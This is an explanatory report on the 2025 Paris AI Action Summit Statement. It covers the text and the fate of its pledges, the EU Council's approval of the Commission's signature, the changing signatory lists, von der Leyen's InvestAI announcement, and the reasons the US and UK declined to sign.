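# The EU's signature of the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit statement

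## What the Statement says and what became of its pledges

The Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet is the closing text of the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and co-chaired with India. The European Commission signed it on behalf of the EU. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The Statement expresses political intent but is not legally binding.

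The Paris summit followed the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. Both earlier summits concentrated on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The French government replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's name. In *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli, then a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, takes "action" to mean the adoption of AI. Bletchley had room for 100 people from 30 countries, while Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100. Caroli thinks the size made consensus much harder, though it suited a host who wanted investors for French AI. The Paris statement had far more signatories than the Bletchley declaration, which had 29, or the Seoul declaration, which had 11.

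The agenda had also widened. *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025), a note from the secretariat of the Council of the European Union, where the 27 member governments vote, lists five themes: AI for public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Work carried over from Bletchley and Seoul fell under trust in AI.

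### The text, paragraph by paragraph

The Statement fills about two pages and has six numbered paragraphs. In the first, the participants say they "have identified priorities and launched concrete actions" to advance the public interest and bridge digital divides. They tie this work to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and base it on three principles: science, "solutions" with a focus on open AI models, and policy standards. A footnote to the title limits the whole text to civil uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits, so it does not cover military AI. The footnotes appear in the version that the French presidency gave to the press, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), but not in the copy on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada.

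Paragraph 2 concerns the "diversity of the AI ecosystem" and the urgency of helping developing countries build AI capacity of their own. Paragraph 3 opens with a long bow to existing work by the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20. Six priorities follow:

- making AI accessible, so as to reduce digital divides
- ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
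- creating the conditions for innovation while avoiding market concentration
- encouraging uses of AI that are good for work, labour markets and sustainable growth
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- reinforcing international cooperation on governance

The signatories "affirmed" these priorities without ranking them or setting a measure or deadline for any of them. The wording is imprecise in places. The third priority, for example, includes the phrase "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development", where a missing comma or "and" makes it unclear whether concentration drives the recovery. The same phrase was in the draft that the Council's secretariat sent to member governments on 7 February.

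The drafters also did not define the main terms in the title and priorities. "Open" has at least two senses. In paragraph 1 it applies to AI models and has its usual technical meaning, that a developer releases the model for others to download, study and adapt. The qualifier "in compliance with countries frameworks" leaves each government free to restrict such releases. In paragraph 2 "open" describes a process that companies, researchers and civil society may join alongside governments. "Inclusive" likewise refers both to who takes part in decisions about AI and to who gains from it, especially developing countries. "Sustainable" covers the electricity use of AI systems, economic growth and the UN goals, so a finance ministry and an environment ministry could both support it. A digital divide is the gap between people or countries with and without access to digital technology. The remedies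 in the text (technical assistance, capacity-building, shared data and computing power) are mostly things that one country or institution provides to another.

Paragraph 3 lists three items under the words "To deliver on these priorities", and paragraph 4 adds a fourth, on the UN. The verbs show how far each commitment goes. The Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator already exists, but "founding members have launched" it, a smaller group than the "we" used for energy and jobs. On energy, "we have discussed" the issues, and the discussion led to "welcoming" an observatory at the International Energy Agency. On jobs, "we recognize the need" for better knowledge through a network of observatories, but no named party undertakes to create the network. Paragraph 4, on global governance, only recognises, underlines and takes note until its last sentence, in which participants "reaffirmed their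 commitment to initiate" two UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel.

One sentence in paragraph 4 became weaker shortly before the summit. The draft of 7 February, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), contained the line "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance." In the published text, the signatories only take note of discussions in other international forums. Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French co-chairs of the summit's governance working group, describe the mapping work in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Over seven months, 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met to chart where AI needs governing and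 who already governs it. The co-chairs published this account under their own names, and the summit's signatories did not adopt it.

In paragraph 5, on trust and safety, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note the voluntary commitments launched there. The paragraph also contains the only sentence in the Statement that begins "We will": the signatories will "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and continue work on transparency. Because the wording is "keep" and "continue", a government can fulfil this pledge by carrying on with what it was already doing. In paragraph 6, the signatories look forward to following up at a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum in Thailand, the 2025 World AI Conference and the AI for Good summit, but nobody is required to report at these events.

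Caroli judged the concrete actions in the text "comparatively few". There are four that one can follow over time.

### The Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator

Public interest AI means data, models and tools that governments and donors build and fund as shared public resources. According to paragraph 3, the platform is to reduce fragmentation among existing projects of this kind and support new ones, in areas including data and model development, auditing, computing power, talent and financing.

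A footnote in the final text names ten founding members of the platform: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. The Council's draft of 7 February had no footnote, and the Élysée's version of 11 February listed all but Switzerland. Four of the ten are EU countries. Italy is not among them and had a reservation about the platform. The EU itself is not a founder either, so the Commission signed on its behalf a text that reports an action by others.

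It is hard to tell exactly what the ten launched, because the project went by several names. Before the summit, MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that French officials spoke of a coming "foundation", while other people called it Public Interest AI. Transformer's *Leaked*, an article on a draft of the Statement, lists the Platform and Incubator as one concrete output and separately mentions a Politico report of an "AI Foundation" with money from governments, companies and philanthropies. At the summit, a single organisation called Current AI appeared, which Fortune (2025) described as a foundation that would make grants for open-source AI, transparency and auditing.

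The Statement doesn't mention Current AI, and Current AI's launch announcement doesn't mention the Platform and Incubator. The case for treating them as one project is that nearly the same countries took part. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists nine country partners, which are the platform's ten founders minus India. Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted* records that all ten adopted a companion text on the same day, backing a "global initiative for AI in the public interest". Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* gives the number of Current AI's government backers as nine but names ten, including India. The platform, the foundation and Current AI are most likely one project at successive stages, and India probably gave it political support without becoming a partner.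 This is inferred from the matching lists, and a separate "incubator" may have existed on paper.

Unlike the Statement, its companion text, *The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025), includes a deadline. The ten signatory governments undertake to identify their contributions and agree on areas of collaboration by 30 June 2025, but they name no sums. They consider access to well-governed, high-quality data, rather than the cost of computing power, the main bottleneck for public interest AI. They also favour smaller models for local needs, which require less data and computing power. Current AI's programme is consistent with this view. It covers data, openness and accountability but not computing power, although President Macron promised computing power in the same press release.

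Most of the money came from sources other than the founding members. Current AI announced $400 million at its launch, from the French government, other governments, philanthropies and companies. Its seven core partners are France, Google, Salesforce and four philanthropic organisations. Computer Weekly reported a target of $2.5 billion over five years. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital told the magazine that Current AI's budget distinguished it from the many AI ethics committees and think tanks.

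Current AI was slow to start spending the money pledged to it. It announced an interim committee in May 2025 and was still looking for its first chief executive in mid-July, when it had "over $400 million" behind it (Current AI, 2025). A year later, *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the organisation had just started spending. Total commitments were a little more than $400 million, including €100 million in French seed money, and the target was still $2.5 billion. In seventeen months, the total had hardly moved from 16 per cent of the goal. By then Current AI had a chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, who had run AI strategy at Mozilla, and a clear proposal for a free "public option" for AI, modelled on the early web. Bdeir stresses that the backers are funders and expect no return.

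Current AI announced closer work with Morocco in July 2025. According to a French government paper on AI projects for Africa, the third phase of "Pionniers de l'IA", a scheme under the state investment plan France 2030, is opening in partnership with Current AI. Morocco and France are both founding members of the platform, and France also provided seed funding for Current AI.

The summit contributed more to this deliverable than to the other three. The host government supplied the seed money, and Current AI's founder, Martin Tisné, was a key organiser of the event. The Statement contributed much less, since it announced a launch that the sponsors had already arranged. Governments that signed it without joining the ten took on none of the cost.

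### The observatory on AI's energy use

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, began a set of activities on AI in 2024, before the Paris summit. That December it held a global conference that, by its own account, helped lay the foundation for the summit's energy outcomes. In Paris, its executive director, Fatih Birol, announced an observatory on energy, AI and data centres, to launch on 10 April. The agency published a large report on energy and AI in April, and the observatory opened in June 2025, according to a later IEA summary of its activities.

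It is a public website with interactive tools showing data centre electricity use by region. It launched with 20 case studies of AI in the energy sector, including schools in Stockholm that use AI to run their heating and ventilation more efficiently. The IEA maintains the site with data from energy and technology companies. For 2026, the agency planned more detailed figures, a survey of how far energy firms use AI, and a special report on AI and energy security.

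The agency delivered this item two months late, and it works. "Welcoming" was the accurate verb, since the agency was already preparing it and the summit gave Birol a chance to present it. The signatories did not undertake to supply it with data, and nothing in the Statement obliges them to act on its findings. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centre demand rose 17 per cent that year, against 3 per cent for electricity demand worldwide. It projects that data centre consumption will double by 2030, even though the power needed per AI task is falling fast.

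France launched a second environmental initiative at the summit, a coalition for sustainable AI with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology. Its 91 initial partners included 37 technology firms and 11 countries. The Statement does not mention the coalition, and including it would have added little force. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp, the directors of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, welcomed Current AI but kept their organisation out of the coalition because its founding document contains no enforceable obligations, and they called such initiatives window-dressing.

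### The network of observatories on jobs

The text is vaguest about the origin of the third item, a network of observatories. The signatories recognise a need to know more about AI's effects on the job market and propose the network to meet it. It is meant to help governments anticipate changes in workplaces, training and education, and to encourage uses of AI that improve skills and working conditions. The network had no named host, whereas the energy item had an existing agency behind it with staff and statistics.

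A network did form, at least as a list of members. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported after the summit that the country had joined a Network of AI Observatories on Work, a voluntary group whose members share knowledge, build expertise and talk to one another. The department treats joining as a separate step from agreeing to the Statement, which suggests that signing did not automatically make a government a member. Its account does not mention a budget, secretariat or publication plan.

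That is weak evidence of a result. It suggests that the network, unlike the energy observatory, grew out of the summit's own preparations, but it does not show what the members have produced since. A government could do what the Statement says by sending its labour researchers to an occasional meeting.

### The UN Dialogue and Scientific Panel

In the last pledge, the signatories "reaffirmed" a commitment from the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states had adopted in September 2024. Governments had already decided in the Compact to set up a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities, and a regular dialogue in which states and other parties would discuss how to govern it. Only the General Assembly, which includes the countries that refused to sign in Paris, could create these UN bodies.

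In August 2025, the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which established both bodies, gave the Panel 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, and set the first two meetings of the Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. These steps follow from the Compact, and the Assembly could have taken them without the Paris summit. The Statement may have helped a little by showing that dozens of governments still wanted the two bodies five months after agreeing to them. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits to be held and for the effort to go into the UN process and other existing commitments instead.

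## How the EU came to sign and how it presented the summit

The Statement creates no legal duties, but the Commission still needed the Council's approval twice, first to negotiate it and then to sign it.

### Why a non-binding text needs approval

The requirement comes from a dispute over a Swiss financial contribution. Switzerland has access to much of the EU's internal market without being a member, and in 2006 it promised to help fund development in the countries that had recently joined. When Croatia joined in 2013, the Commission negotiated a further Swiss contribution of 45 million francs, in an addendum that neither side considered legally binding. Two members of the Commission signed it without asking the Council first. The Council sued, ten national governments intervened on its side, and in *Council v Commission* (2016) the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to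 sign.

The Commission had argued that, because the EU treaties make it responsible for representing the Union abroad, it could sign a political text by itself if the text matched a position the Council had already taken. The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that signing an agreement with another country, binding or not, means weighing the Union's interests and reconciling them where they conflict, and that the treaties give that kind of policy-making to the Council. Even if the Council has given a mandate to negotiate, it has to examine the finished text, because nobody knows when talks begin what that text will contain.

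In the Council of the EU's *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016), the Council's lawyers concluded from the ruling that the Council must explicitly approve both the opening of negotiations and the signature. They applied this to multilateral as well as bilateral texts, including those that one institution signs in its own name instead of the Union's. Their reading is a little broader than the judges' decision required, since the Swiss case concerned the signature of a bilateral text. The lawyers were also writing for the Council, which had won the case.

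In practice the Commission accepted this. In December 2017 the secretaries-general of the Council, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service agreed on working arrangements for non-binding instruments. According to the Council of the EU's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017), the arrangements were meant to get information and texts to the Council early enough for it to use its powers. The Council's secretariat cited these arrangements when it asked governments to approve the Paris text.

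All this determines who decides within the EU, without adding to the EU's obligations to others. The procedure for concluding treaties, which usually involves the European Parliament, does not apply to non-binding texts, and the Council's approval gave the other signatories no legal claim on the Union. On the Court's reasoning, though, a signature states EU policy, so a government that disliked the Statement had a reason to object to it even though it imposed no duties.

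### From the first note to the vote

On 19 November 2024 the Commission told the Council that it intended to take part in the summit and endorse any resulting statements. There was no agreed text yet. The title in the Austrian Parliament's *Note on the Commission's participation in the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Summit* (2024) refers only to "possible" declarations.

The Council gave the mandate to negotiate on 2 December, at a meeting of employment and social affairs ministers. The Council is legally a single body, so any group of ministers can adopt "A" items, which officials have already settled and which need no debate. The mandate was presumably adopted this way, since the Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2025) record discussions that day of traineeships, labour shortages and work-life balance, but none of AI. The Council of the EU's *List of 'A' Items* (2024) for the same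 meeting included matters outside employment and social affairs, such as an energy memorandum with Saudi Arabia and a UN declaration on desertification.

France did not put its plans on the agenda of the telecommunications ministers, who deal with digital policy, until their 6 December meeting, four days after the mandate. In its *AI Action Summit* note (2024), France hoped for three main results: a global platform for building AI capacity, more environmentally sustainable AI, and a clearer and more inclusive system of global governance. It also promised "standards", including ways to identify AI-generated content, but the Statement did not include these as a concrete action.

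National officials discussed drafts in the Council of the European Union's telecommunications working party on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025. Austria sent written comments, according to the Austrian Parliament's register of Council papers. The Commission submitted the final text on 4 February. The Council said this text had been revised to reflect delegations' feedback. Its secretariat had used almost the same sentence about the Seoul summit texts nine months earlier, so the statement is poor evidence of how much governments changed the text.

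On 5 February the member states' ambassadors in Brussels chose the written procedure, in which governments vote by written reply instead of at a meeting. The Council of the EU's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set a deadline of noon the next day for a yes or no answer. Nobody could propose an amendment at that stage. The secretariat then extended the deadline twice, first to 17:00 on 6 February and then to noon on 7 February, according to the German copies of the notice, the Council of the EU's *Schriftliches Verfahren zur Billigung der Erklärung* (2025) and its second revision. Neither gives a reason, but at least one government probably needed more time. The procedure closed at 19:09 on 6 February, well before the new limit, with every delegation in favour, as the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025)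 records.

Governments therefore had a little over two days with the final text. Their unanimity is not a sign of great enthusiasm, because all delegations had also voted in favour of two earlier AI declarations in the same way. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2024) records the approval in July 2024 of a declaration from a summit in India. Another notice of the same title records the approval that December of a declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. The December vote closed two weeks after the summit it concerned.

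Only Italy recorded a reservation. It voted yes but attached a statement that it would decide later whether to join the Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, since "there are not enough details about it available to date". The Council included this in its minutes without changing the text. Italy's complaint was reasonable, given how many names the project had at the time. Italy's reservation also confirms that its government did not think a vote for the Statement committed it to the platform, which was the only item in the text likely to cost members much money.

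### Which wording the governments approved

It is unclear whether the organisers weakened the line on mapping AI governance in the last few days before they issued the text in Paris. The copy that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February, the day after the vote, has stronger wording than the Paris text, but the leaked draft in Transformer, dated 30 January, already has the weaker wording. The leaked draft and the Council's copy otherwise differ only in the footnote on civil uses.

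The organisers may have strengthened the sentence in early February and then reversed the change. Alternatively, two versions may have been circulating, and the EU may have voted on the one that the organisers later dropped.

The governments voted on document 5812/25 ADD 1 of 4 February, whose distribution the Council restricted. The copy of 7 February is a revision of that document, and its cover note lists only "a minor update in the title". The text the governments approved therefore probably contained the line on mapping, and the Commission probably signed a slightly different text, but this inference depends on that one phrase being accurate. The title update may have been the footnote on civil uses, which is attached to the title and is missing from the leaked draft.

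For the AI Seoul Summit, the secretariat used the Council of the EU's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024) to ask governments to agree that the texts could still change if the substance of the EU's positions stayed the same. It also combined the two approvals, since the organisers had announced late that there would be documents to sign. The note on Paris had no clause allowing late changes. Strictly, then, the Commission had permission to sign only the text of 4 February, and the Court had insisted that the Council check the actual content.

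The difference hardly matters in practice, because the new sentence removed a claim about past work and added no promise. All 27 member states also signed the version issued in Paris themselves, so none was in a good position to complain about it.

### Who signed

The list of signatories changed more than the text did. The Élysée press office's first version, of 11 February, seems to have been compiled in a hurry. It has 73 numbered entries, lists Estonia twice, and mixes states with international organisations, campaign groups, research institutes and the AI company Hugging Face. The copy from the Prime Minister of Canada drops most of the organisations and adds Cambodia. A later list has three more countries in total, although it omits three earlier names.

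| List | Countries | Entry for the EU | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Élysée, 11 February 2025 | 57, not counting Estonia twice | "European Commission (and the 27 member states)" | African Union Commission and 13 other organisations |
| Prime Minister of Canada | 58 | European Union | African Union Commission |
| Later list | 61, without South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and the Vatican | European Union | African Union Commission |

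At least six governments must have joined between the second list and the third to make up for the three that disappeared. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reports that the Élysée said on the day itself that more countries might sign. It is less clear why South Africa, the Emirates and the Vatican disappeared from the list. They may have withdrawn, or the organisers may have listed them too early. Either is possible, because removing a name from a non-binding text requires no formal step.

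Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reported that "around a hundred" countries backed the Statement's call for better coordination, but that is roughly the number that attended. About 60 signed, and 27 of those were EU member states, which appear individually on the first two lists in addition to the EU's own entry.

"European Union" is the more accurate name for that entry, because the Council had authorised the Commission to act on behalf of the Union. The brackets in the first version could suggest that the Commission had signed for each member state, which it had no authority to do. In the Council lawyers' view, the Commission would have needed the same approval under either name.

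### Von der Leyen's speech and InvestAI

The Commission said very little about the Statement in public. Its press release before the summit, *President von der Leyen and Executive Vice-Presidents Virkkunen and Séjourné attend* (2025), referred to a global consensus on an ethical approach that would let innovation "flourish", but did not mention a text to sign. The Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen participates in AI Action Summit* (2025) was mostly about two EU projects: a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose AI models comply with the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI; and a network of "AI factories", public supercomputing centres open to start-ups and researchers.

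In her speech at the closing session on 11 February, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen (2025) did not mention the Statement either. She spoke about Europe's place in what she called the global race for AI and rejected the view that the United States and China had already won. She said that the race was "far from over", that most of the world's industries had barely begun to use the technology, and that Europe should concentrate on industrial adoption instead of chasing other countries' strengths. She described a "distinct European brand of AI" with three features: the use of AI in complex industries, with Europe's own manufacturing data; cooperation across borders and disciplines; and open source.

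Von der Leyen's remarks partly overlap with the Statement, especially on open source and on spreading benefits to poorer countries. She also gave full support to the new "AI Foundation", although the EU was not one of its founders. Unlike the Statement, she presented AI as a race and talked about how Europe could lead it.

In a few sentences on regulation, she said the AI Act gives 450 million people a single set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones, and that safety is good for business. She then added, "we have to cut red tape. And we will." These positions are compatible in principle, since one law can be simpler than 27, but she did not say which rules she meant to cut.

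The main announcement was InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise", as she put it, €200 billion for AI in Europe. This was a target for investment from all sources, not an amount of new EU spending. Companies and investors in a group called the European AI Champions Initiative had pledged €150 billion, and the EU would "top up" this sum by €50 billion. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the Commission's first contribution would come from existing EU programmes such as Horizon Europe, the research fund. Public money would absorb some of the risk to attract more private investment. Member states could add money from their regional development funds.

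The most definite part was a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", computing centres for training very large models. Each would have around 100,000 of the latest AI chips, about four times as many as the AI factories then under construction. Von der Leyen compared them to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries share. She also said that the EU had already "set up a record of 12 AI factories". But according to the Commission's own announcements that week, it had named only seven, in December, and was due to choose five more in March.

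### EU policy after the summit

The speech was a better guide than the Statement to what the EU did next. The first example came within hours, when the Commission's work programme for 2025, also adopted on 11 February, listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. This 2022 proposal would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to claim damages, partly by giving them access to evidence and easing the burden of proof. The Commission explained that it foresaw no agreement on the proposal, and it later withdrew it. The Statement calls for "protection of consumers" to be part of a global reflection on AI, which is too weak a phrase to count against dropping a particular consumer law.

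Work on the code of practice continued, and the Commission received the finished version in July 2025. It covers transparency, copyright and, for the most advanced models, safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, while Meta refused. Companies can choose not to sign, but the AI Act still imposes the duties behind the code and lets the Commission fine developers that break them, which the Paris Statement does not. When the Commission presented the code at the summit, the law behind it was already in place and did not depend on the Statement.

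The promise to cut red tape led to the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Its main effect on the AI Act was to delay the rules for high-risk AI. The rules for systems such as those used in hiring or credit decisions were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products a year later. The Council's negotiating position moved the first date back 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second to 2 August 2028, according to a summary on the website of the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York (EACCNY). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the final law kept those dates and took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

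The Omnibus added rules as well as postponing them. The Council wanted stronger powers for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, and a new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. But the postponed rules are a large part of the AI Act's safety rules, and the EU had signed a Statement that lists "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI among its priorities. Postponing them did not contradict the Statement, because it has no dates and lists innovation as a separate priority.

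In February 2025, the European Commission said it would launch an "Apply AI" initiative later that year to get more companies and public services to use AI. It sent its *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) to the Council that October.

The gigafactories have taken longer. In November 2026 von der Leyen told EU leaders in Dublin that Europe planned seven of them for about €30 billion, according to *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (Xinhua, November 2026). The number had grown from four, but 21 months after the Paris speech they were still plans. She now thought Europe needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty. That was two and a half times InvestAI's target, though for a wider goal. Later that month the EU's special envoy for industrial AI warned that Europe risked falling further behind without immediate action, according to *Europe must seize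 opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (EUbusiness, November 2026).

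## Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign

The United States and the United Kingdom had both signed similar non-binding declarations at earlier AI summits. They refused this one because of its wording, what a signature would signal, or both. Neither government has named a sentence it objected to. Other countries may have refused too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was in Paris, writes in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that several from the Bletchley process did, though he doesn't name them.

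### Vance's speech

The US government gave no official reason, as Agence Europe reported at the time. Journalists looked for one in the speech that Vice President JD Vance gave to the summit on 11 February, shortly before von der Leyen spoke. It was his first speech abroad as vice president, and according to CSIS he left without hearing her speech.

Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists four priorities: keeping American AI the global "gold standard", avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and making sure growth from AI benefits workers.

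Vance spent much of the speech on regulation, which he said could kill a transformative industry "just as it's taking off" if it was excessive. He said the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, made American companies take down content and police "so-called misinformation". The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, burdened smaller firms with endless legal costs, he said, and some had blocked European users to avoid it. He also warned that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

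Vance also warned countries about partnering with authoritarian regimes that subsidise and export cheap technology, from security cameras to 5G equipment. Buying it, he said, "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Vance did not name China, which signed the Statement the same day.

The speech only partly explains the refusal. The Statement mentions neither of the two EU laws and regulates nothing. Its closest link to the speech is the signatories' promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", which an administration that sees misinformation rules as censorship would be unlikely to welcome, but none of the reported American objections mentions that promise. China's signature is also an unlikely reason, since the United States signed the next summit's declaration alongside China, Russia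 and Iran.

### The reported American objections

The Biden administration had contributed to the draft, according to Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast*, but Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden three weeks before the summit. As the summit opened, sources told Axios that the United States was unlikely to sign the text as it stood. Later reports of specific objections all came from unnamed people or from newspapers that gave no source.

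The best-sourced objection concerns multilateralism. The Financial Times, in a report reposted by Unique Tokens as *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, cited an official from a signatory country, present for the talks, who said that language on multilateralism had put the Americans off. The Statement contains plenty of such language, including the priority on international governance and the commitment to the two UN bodies. Some coverage overstated this language. The Law Gazette quoted a demand for "a strong, inclusive global governance framework", but those words are not in the Statement.

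The Times reported a different complaint, in an article that Storyfa reposted as *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*. It said the US administration opposed the words "inclusive and sustainable" and had pushed for their removal. If so, the effort failed, because both words remained in the title, the priorities and the last sentence. CSIS adds "diversity" to the reported objections, but in the Council of the European Union's copy of the text, that word refers only to the AI ecosystem and to languages. The nearest reference to diversity in the American political sense was a single mention of gender equality, in a list of topics for "global reflection".

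A third set of objections comes from a report in The Times, cited in RUSI's commentary. It said on the first day that the United States had insisted on no reference to existential risk, the environmental impacts of AI or the United Nations. The final text met only the first of these conditions. It does not mention existential risk, but it names the UN repeatedly and promotes "an international discussion on AI and environment". The omission of existential risk was not necessarily a concession to Washington, because the leaked draft of 30 January had nothing on it either, and Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that speakers at the summit dismissed the idea as science fiction from the opening address onwards.

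A year later, at the next summit, an American official came close to publicly confirming most of this. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, adding that the administration had said so many times. He called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses for bureaucracy. He also singled out the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Statement supports, as a forum with "a general atmosphere of fear".

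Kratsios was speaking a year after the decision of February 2025, not explaining it, and the administration's views may have hardened in that time. But he criticised much the same things the US had reportedly objected to: international governance, the UN, the environment and inclusion. The reports are therefore probably right about what the Americans disliked. They don't show which objection was decisive, or whether anything less than a complete rewrite would have changed the outcome.

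### The British explanation

The British government said it "agreed with much of the leader's declaration" but did not sign because it felt the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

This is a fair description of the text. The paragraph on governance is vague, and the text does not cover how hostile states or criminals might use AI. However, the earlier summits also excluded military AI, and the United Kingdom hosted the first of them and signed its declaration.

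Other British accounts are hard to reconcile with the official one. A person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which is nearly the opposite of the official complaint that it lacked clarity and left things out. *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) reports that Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, spoke of "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, told the BBC that he found it hard to identify what in the Statement the government disagreed with.

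Members of the House of Lords questioned the government about its refusal to sign. In February the science minister, Lord Vallance, repeated the official reason almost word for word in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On 29 April Baroness Kramer asked him which words the government had wanted to remove. He offered to write to her with "the precise details", according to the record of the debate on Parallel Parliament (2025), and turned to the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Another peer raised the refusal in July. Twycross (2025), replying for the government in a letter of 24 July, used the February wording again and named no clause, although a government with a specific drafting complaint could have identified it in the five months since the summit.

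Another possible explanation is that Britain followed the United States. The prime minister's office denied this. "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest," a spokesperson told the BBC. The spokesperson also claimed not to be aware of "the US reasons or position", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. That is hard to believe, because reports of the American objections were already public on 10 February, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Politico that Britain was still negotiating. Kyle called the United States an "unignorable force" in the same interview.

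Some facts support the denial. The United Kingdom signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, so it evidently did not share the American dislike of the word "sustainable". The Times reported that Kyle also said that week that Britain would not soften its online safety rules to please Washington and would go ahead with mandatory testing of AI models, including American companies' models. The emphasis on security was also more than a temporary excuse, since the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the summit.

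Britain may have refused to sign in order to please the United States. Henry de Zoete, who had advised Rishi Sunak on AI when Sunak was prime minister, thought refusing won goodwill in Washington while giving up little. Trump was imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium that would hit Britain, and the government was trying to stay on good terms with him. Signing a non-binding text would have annoyed the White House for little benefit. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". But Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, told the BBC that the government risked undercutting its credibility as a leader on safe AI.

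Both reasons probably played a part. British officials probably did think the text dealt too little with security, but they had signed non-binding declarations before, and the American refusal made it easy not to sign this one. No published document shows that the United Kingdom acted at the United States' request, and it may not have needed a request. The United Kingdom's actions a year later make the official reason look even weaker.

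### The New Delhi declaration

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU all endorsed its declaration. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, as endorsers. Dawn reported 86 countries when the text came out, while Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) mentions 91 countries and organisations.

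The new text was no more binding than the Paris one. The difference lies in the vocabulary.

| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Cooperation on international governance is a priority; signatories reaffirm a commitment to two UN bodies | The word "governance" does not appear; cooperation is to respect "national sovereignty" |
| United Nations | Named repeatedly | Not named |
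| Sustainability | In the title and the priorities | "Energy efficient AI systems"; the word "sustainable" does not appear |
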